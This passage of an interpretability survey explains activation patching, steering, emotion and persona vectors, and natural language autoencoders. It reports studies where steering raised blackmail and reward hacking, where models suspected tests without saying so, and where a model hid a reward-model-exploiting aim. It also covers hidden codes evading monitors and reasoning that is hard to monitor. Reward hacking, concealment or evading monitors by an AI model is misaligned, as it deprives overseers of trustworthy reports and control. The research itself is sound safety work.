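Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model and finds that the old and new hidden states at layer 20 have an average cosine of 0.98. Whether this is high depends on the average for unrelated texts at that layer, and if that is 0.97, the result shows very little. The researcher should also leave out the first token and look for other positions with extreme values. Attention sinks do not reliably mark these positions in every model. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that the sink tokens are less consistently the ones with the largest activations in some newer designs, which replace part of the attention with a linear form that needs less compute.

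The researcher should next mean-centre the vectors by subtracting each model's own mean. Fine-tuning may have added the same vector to every hidden state, and centring would hide this, so the researcher should report the difference between the two means separately. If a few entries still produce most of the cosine, it is worth repeating the comparison without them or after standardising the entries. If the conclusion changes, it depended mostly on those few entries. For CKA, the researcher should use many more texts than the vectors have entries, and compare the score with that for shuffled texts.

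The researcher can test how much the difference affects the old model's predictions by copying the new hidden states into it at layer 20 and measuring how much its next-token probabilities change. None of these corrections measures that effect.

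## Does the model use what researchers find in the vector?

A probe can read a concept from activation vectors even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. For example, GPT-2's activation vectors for the days of the week form a circle, but the model can't correctly answer which day is two days after Monday. A concept may also just occur alongside something else that the model uses. If all the angry messages in a dataset are short, a probe for anger may be detecting length instead. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the vector while the model runs, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes as expected.

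### Three ways to change a vector

Activation patching replaces a vector with the one from another run. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the vector, and ablation removes the part of the vector along a direction. In the table, $h$ = (5, 0) is the current vector, $h'$ = (0, 10) is the vector at the same place in another run, and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction of length 1.

| Intervention | New vector | Result |
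|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h'$ | (0, 10) |
| Patching along $v$ only | $h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$ | (8, 4) |
| Steering with α = 5 | $h + \alpha v$ | (8, 4) |
| Ablation | $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | (3.2, −2.4) |

The projections of $h$ and $h'$ on $v$ are 3 and 8, so patching along $v$ adds $5v$. Steering with α = 5 makes the same change here, but steering adds the same amount to every vector, while the amount patching adds depends on the difference between the two projections. The J-lens swaps described earlier also change only chosen coordinates of a vector.

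### Patching a fact

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model stores the location, a researcher runs it on the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the second prompt and replaces one vector, such as the hidden state at the end of "Colosseum" after layer 10, with the corresponding vector from the first run. If the model answers "Paris", that vector carries enough information to determine the answer.

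The patch may also shift the model's output only part of the way towards "Paris", so researchers need a graded measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and 2 after the patch. Changing the whole prompt raises the difference by 8 and the patch raises it by 6, so the patch recovers 75% of the effect.

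Probabilities would distort the comparison. Suppose two patches each raise the logit difference by 2, and "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. If the difference starts at −4, the first patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.12, and the second raises it from 0.12 to 0.50. The second patch looks almost four times as important, although both add the same amount to the logit difference.

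Patching too many hidden states at once makes the experiment uninformative. If two prompts have equal length and the researcher replaces the hidden states at every position in a layer with those from the other prompt, the model must produce exactly the other prompt's output, because the later layers compute only from those hidden states. Researchers therefore usually patch one position in one layer at a time.

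According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a vector from the run with the desired answer into the other run tests whether the vector is sufficient for that answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. If two attention heads both supply "Paris" and either is enough, the tests will show that each head is sufficient but not necessary.

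### When one direction does more than the whole vector

To find out which part of a vector matters, researchers can train a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. This method is called distributed alignment search, or DAS. Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can find a direction that produces the desired output when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

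Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, it computes the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*). It then doubles the second value and adds the third, so the output is *x*. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other run's input is 3, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching only the first value or only the second doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first value into a change in the second, which is normally 0. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction, when the output normally comes entirely from the third value.

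Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differ only in this order and measured the percentage by which the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% means that the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means that it prefers the wrong name.

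| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, a direction's disconnected part is the part that can't affect the block's output. The block's 3,072 neurons feed into a stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on it. The residual stream has no part that every later component ignores, so the researchers approximated the disconnected part there as the part that doesn't affect the queries of three attention heads known to matter for this task. If the model uses a direction, removing its disconnected part should make little difference to the effect of patching it. The effect stays about the same for the residual stream, but most of it disappears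 for the MLP block. Patching all the block's neurons has no such effect. The researchers could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

Similar directions made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Fact editing, which changes a model's weights to overwrite a fact, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues think this may be because the edits, like these directions, activate a dormant pathway.

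In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network partly supports the first objection, because rotating its hidden values can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues had already noted this, but added that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

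In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a test that doesn't depend on what counts as an illusion. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole vector, which involves no training. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the vectors in the two runs differ by (2, 1), and the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of the first entry and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Copying the whole vector raises the logit difference by 4 − 1 = 3, but copying only the first entry raises it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

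DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it found a direction in the final hidden state that moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across the fourteen models as a group. Inside the network, DAS also found effects in some places where patching the whole vector had no significant effect.

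By this test, the 46.7% for the MLP block clearly exceeds what the block normally contributes, whether or not it counts as an illusion. Even the successful direction in the residual stream overshoots somewhat, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. The model seems to use name order at that point, but the larger number isn't evidence that DAS has isolated name order more cleanly.

### Emotion vectors

Steering is more common when researchers want to influence long answers or behaviour over many steps. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They then recorded its hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the network and averaged them from the 50th token of each story onward,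 since the emotion should be clear by then.

The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. It could still contain things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also recorded activations on neutral dialogues. They found the main directions that together account for half the variance in those neutral activations, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

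Adding the vectors changed Claude's preferences and behaviour. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering experiments on blackmail and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Adding the "desperate" vector made both more common, and adding the "calm" vector made them less common. The vectors came from stories about fictional characters, yet they also affected what Claude did as an assistant.

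In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma-2-27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Claude again wrote the stories. The main axis of the vectors separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of 45 emotions, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

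The second axis, arousal, separates excited states from calm ones. It correlated with human ratings at 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66, but appeared only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. Hollowell therefore doesn't count it as replicated. The emotions also formed similar families, though about a third of them changed family when the clustering started from a different random seed.

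Hollowell did not test steering, so the replication supports the claims about the vectors' geometry but not those about their effect on behaviour. The geometry alone is weak evidence that the model uses the vectors, because much of it was already present in Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had run, where the correlation for pleasantness was 0.48.

Smaller studies have tried steering on open models, with mixed results. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave two models a choice between a proper solution and a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the effects were reversed. This pilot used only four prompts, so it can't show whether size explains the difference.

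### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

The researchers used the vectors to predict how strongly an answer would show a trait before the model began writing it. To do this, they projected the hidden state at the last token of the prompt onto the trait's vector. Across prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees, this projection correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.75 to 0.83. Most of the correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind. A monitor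 that uses this projection might therefore detect an instruction to flatter the user in the system prompt but miss a subtler change.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. The shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Steering provided causal evidence, since adding a vector made the trait stronger and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model made the trait weaker. Strong subtraction also hurt general performance. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the change in character with less harm to performance, presumably because the vector already supplied some of the shift that the weights would otherwise have learned to produce.

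### Separating the steered state from the words

A steered model writes different text, then reads that text when it continues. If a model steered towards despair later makes a desperate choice, it may just be responding to its own gloomy sentences. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to exclude this explanation. ("Valence" means how good or bad a state is.)

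Their vector is the average activation for passages about four positive states, such as serenity, minus the average for four negative ones, such as dread. In each session, a model wrote without steering about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. The researchers then reran the model on the finished text, adding the vector only during the visits to one zone. They then switched steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

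The text was identical in every condition, and only the KV cache differed, which stores the keys and values that attention heads use to look up earlier positions. Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven models they tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

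So in these models, a steered state can influence later choices without any cue in the text. The model seems to treat the state as a property of the place rather than as a memory of how the model itself felt. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya instead of the model, steering them moved the model's choice about as much. It also changed the model's predictions for Sam, who had never been to either zone.

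Earlier versions of one of the models, OLMo-2-32B, show that a model can encode a concept without using it in a particular way. The valence vector points in almost the same direction before and after the model's training as an assistant, but the base model's choices hardly depended on it. That dependence emerged mainly during preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. A probe could detect valence at every stage without revealing this change.

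### Specific effects and general damage

Steering and patching can both produce vectors that the model would never compute on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such vectors across a wide range of methods. They can be harmless, but the paper also constructs examples in which an unnatural vector activates a hidden pathway and seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Adding a long vector can also cause a problem, because normalisation then shrinks everything else in the hidden state.

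The simplest control is to add random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this for a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B-IT use analogies. Random vectors left the main score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. The analogy vector's effect therefore doesn't come from its length alone.

But random vectors are a weak comparison, because most random directions have little effect on the model. So Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and added them at the same length. In the five models with a valence effect, these vectors changed the model's choice less than the valence vector did. Some shifted the choice in the same direction whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests that the model was avoiding the zone in response to steering of any kind.

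Testing several strengths and both signs helps detect such general effects. If a direction controls a concept, subtracting it should do the opposite of adding it, and the effect should grow steadily with strength over some range. *From Geometry to Behavior* found that subtracting the analogy vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally invite analogies. Berg and Kaiser asked models which zone they would rather *avoid*, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question.

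Steering strengths are hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models at similar strengths and measured the change in the target emotion's activation. The changes ranged from 16 to 7,591, largely because some models' activation vectors are much more anisotropic than others'. Berg and Kaiser avoid part of this problem by setting the strength relative to the typical length of each model's hidden states.

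Researchers also need to check that the model still works under steering. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that stronger steering makes text more emotional, but too much can change its meaning. Berg and Kaiser kept steering weak enough that each model still wrote coherent text, and asked the models to repeat an earlier passage word for word. Most could still do this at higher strengths, but Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B became much worse at it, so their choices under strong steering may partly reflect damaged memory.

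### When an ablation has no effect

Even if removing a direction changes nothing, the model may still normally use it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others showing that later components, normally inactive, can take over when researchers ablate an earlier one. The model may also hold the same information at another position or in another direction. Researchers can test for such compensation by keeping later activations at their normal values during the ablation, much as Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space values fixed.

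An ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the information it removes. LLaMA2-7B, for example, gets much worse when researchers set its massive activations to zero, although these carry almost no information about the text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation for most purposes. A patched vector comes from a real run, and patching from several different prompts can show which differences between them matter.

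## Can a language model describe an activation vector in words?

Patching and steering can test an idea about a vector, but someone has to have the idea first. Lenses and dictionary features can suggest one, but they produce lists of words or passages that a person has to interpret. Several groups have therefore tried having a language model describe a vector in ordinary sentences. The descriptions are easy to read, and some have led researchers to causes they had not thought of. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so it is hard to tell which parts of a description are true.

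### Inserting a vector into another prompt

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), needs no training. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the hidden state at "Davis" encodes in "Miles Davis plays the". They save that vector and write a second prompt with a pattern, such as "Syria: a country in the Middle East. Samsung: an electronics company. x:". While the model runs on this prompt, they replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved vector. If the model continues with "an American jazz trumpeter", the vector contained enough information to identify Miles Davis.

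The model may have taken only the name from the vector and supplied "jazz" and "trumpeter" from its weights, as it would if the prompt had included the name. Every method that uses a language model to read vectors has this problem.

The model must also interpret a vector in a place where it would not normally appear. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that a copy of a model not trained for this task wrote nonsense when they replaced an input embedding with a later layer's vector. They consider training a model for the task substantially more effective.

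### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a model to answer questions about vectors. The researchers need training vectors whose content they already know, so they put an instruction in the prompt. In one example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers save vectors from the conversation and train the model to answer questions about how the assistant will behave.

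In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues added more kinds of training data and called the resulting models activation oracles. These also learn to answer yes-or-no questions and to predict the tokens before or after the vector's position. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how an oracle takes in a vector $h$. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the hidden state $r$ at that token becomes

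$$r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

This rescales $h$ to the length of $r$ and adds it to $r$. If $r$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $h$ is (0, 10), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question as usual.

The main weakness of oracles is that training them requires questions with known answers. Nobody can label a large set of vectors by whether the model was secretly planning to deceive someone, so an oracle has to generalise to such questions from easier ones. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. When asked why an assistant had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

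### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no labelled answers because it checks each description against the vector. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to compute $h$ from $z$ alone. If the result is close to $h$, the text must have preserved much of the information in $h$.

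The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The researchers prompt the verbaliser to describe a vector, and they replace the embedding of a special token in the prompt with a rescaled $h$. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ comes from. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and the researchers take its hidden state at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the vector the researchers want. A learned matrix and constant therefore convert it into the reconstruction.

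Training minimises the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\, \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AV stands for the verbaliser and AR for the reconstructor. The researchers first scale every vector to length 1, so the descriptions don't have to preserve its length.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and vectors as targets. The verbaliser is harder to train because it produces words, which can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with $-\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$ as its reward. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each vector. If three of them lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the one with an error of 0.3 and less likely to write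 the one with an error of 0.5.

Before this, both models get a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. Reinforcement learning then penalises the verbaliser for moving far from this starting point, so the descriptions take their style, and perhaps some of their content, from Claude's guesses about how language models work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

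They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

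### Editing a description

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two vectors.

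This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts gave odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that change the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because adding a "mouse" direction could change the rhyme even if the model had not planned on "rabbit".

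In another experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one vector and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

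### From Russian answers to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions of the activation vectors mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would answer in, and hardly any others.

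This suggested that the model was treating weak cues as signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

This is some of the best evidence for the method, since the descriptions led to a guess that the training data confirmed. It also shows an advantage over oracles. Someone would have had to think of asking an oracle whether the user was Russian, and the oracle might have answered yes because the question suggested it.

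In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged code tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how dictionary features affect an output. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think the model had planned to deceive.

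### Suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing so. To look for unwritten suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the vectors at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in at least one description.

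If even 0.1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would flag about 5% of responses, so its results on ordinary use are important. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a flag rate below 1% on claude.ai conversations, compared with 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rule also flagged 2 of 50 internal programming sessions, but in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations.

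Tests differ from ordinary use in many ways, and the verbaliser is itself a version of Claude, so it might recognise a typical exam question from the vector even if the target model had not treated it as a test. The researchers therefore also steered the target towards or away from awareness of testing. The measured rate rose when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away, which shows that the verbaliser detects such a direction when it is present. When they rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

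Researchers can use the measure to compare tests, but 26% doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model stated openly, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage about the test.

### Searching for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested the method on the model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model and hide this aim. The Jacobian lens researchers studied this model too. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford paper on such biases. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved strangely, for instance why it put chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability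 tools.

Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser could have supplied the name from its own weights rather than from the vector, because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and had the same knowledge. But the vector does seem to matter, because autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models in this way. The agent failed in at least 85% of attempts. When it could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

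### Invented details

The verbaliser often invents details, which researchers call confabulation. One description of the rabbit poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text didn't mention, although it was about the right subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims against the original texts. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. They also described the vectors at the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. They therefore look for themes that recur across the descriptions and try to confirm any finding with another method.

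In an outside evaluation, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, 76 to 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbaliser produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because a correct guess about the next sentence may also count as unsupported.

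The descriptions were still informative enough that a judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99% of the time. A description with the wrong name can still indicate that the text is about a person's real name, which is enough to rule out most other continuations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and saw unsupported claims and writing errors increase as reconstruction improved. The models and judges differed, so the trend may not be the same everywhere. But neither group saw the decrease in false claims that one would expect if better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

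### Does good reconstruction imply a true description?

The reconstructor in these autoencoders receives only the text, so if it recovers the vector, the text must carry information about what the vector contains. This is part of the case for these autoencoders, but it doesn't prove that the text describes the vector, because the information may not be in what the words mean to a human reader.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a hidden code in the order or choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs in the descriptions, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it doesn't depend much on exact wording. It got worse still when they compressed the descriptions to two or three sentences, but that also removes content. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled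 while reconstruction improved. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require readable descriptions, which result from the warm start and the penalty.

Denamganaï proves more generally that reconstruction scores can't show whether descriptions use words in their ordinary sense. If the verbaliser swapped "cat" and "dog" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every score would stay the same, but readers would be misled. Paraphrasing or translating the descriptions wouldn't reveal the swap, because both preserve the wrong meaning. To check for such private conventions, Denamganaï gave descriptions from Qwen's autoencoder to the reconstructor from Gemma's. It did no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor, so Qwen's verbaliser seems to use words in the ordinary way. When Qwen's reconstructor was given Gemma's descriptions, there was some evidence of a private convention.

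Zhang and Turner tested something close to the imagined case by starting an autoencoder from implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. An autoencoder can therefore score well even when its descriptions are mostly wrong.

Individual claims are also hard to check by reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Deleting a false claim about a related subject increased the error more than deleting one about an unrelated subject, which suggests that wrong details can still help the reconstructor.

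A description can also reconstruct most of a vector and omit the part that matters. In the J-space experiments, the part of a concept's vector that drove the model's answers accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance could miss all of a part that small. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a possible sign of this. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

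Lek and colleagues point out that some true statements don't reduce the squared error. Suppose a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, the best guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the best guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the description.

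Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use "horizontal" to identify the right one. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported, compared with 78% for the standard method, and the descriptions were about as informative.

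Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims in the descriptions and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Such a reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it doesn't directly improve claims about the model's reasoning, which an auditor needs most.

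### What the descriptions add to the text

Someone auditing a model usually has the conversation, so a description of a vector is useful only if it reveals something the conversation doesn't. Bazzani and Mossing, who worked on this with Anthropic, found some cases by asking Qwen3-8B about the author of a text, such as the author's native language. The model answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activation vectors than from the text, so the vectors held information that it could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would gain less from the descriptions.

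Descriptions can also reveal what fine-tuning added. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's vector from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbaliser. This recovered the word for most of the models.

Denamganaï's tests were less favourable. A judge read a description of one vector from near the end of a conversation and had to pick the true summary of that conversation. A score of 0% meant it did no better than a judge given a description from another conversation, and 100% meant it always picked the true summary. For Qwen2.5-7B, methods based on the description or the vector scored 58 to 74% when the wrong summaries came from other conversations. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when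 the wrong summaries were copies of the true one with one or two facts changed. A judge given the conversation itself scored 92 to 100%.

This is a hard test for a method that its inventors recommend only for themes that recur across many tokens. But the descriptions also failed on a question that the text couldn't answer. Denamganaï put a hint to a multiple-choice question in the prompt, then reran the model without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could tell from the vector whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that better training didn't help with a similar question about hints, and suggested that the vectors might not contain the information. In Denamganaï's two models, they did contain it.

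An activation oracle did not close the gap either. Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text," so specific questions might have worked better.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the model. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. An AI agent had to predict from the original conversation whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Access to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either of two target models.

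The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoders' outputs identified the edited part as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally.

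These results suggest that descriptions are better at showing what a model represents than why it acts as it does. The model that writes the descriptions doesn't have to be a copy of the model being studied. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model described the vectors of larger models better than verbalisers matched to those models did.

### From descriptions to monitors

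Monitoring is also difficult because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every vector, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring vectors instead. This helped detect that a model had fabricated information, because the relevant content was present throughout the fabricated passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word was mostly readable at the start of the model's answer and averaging diluted it.

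Interest in such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach an answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

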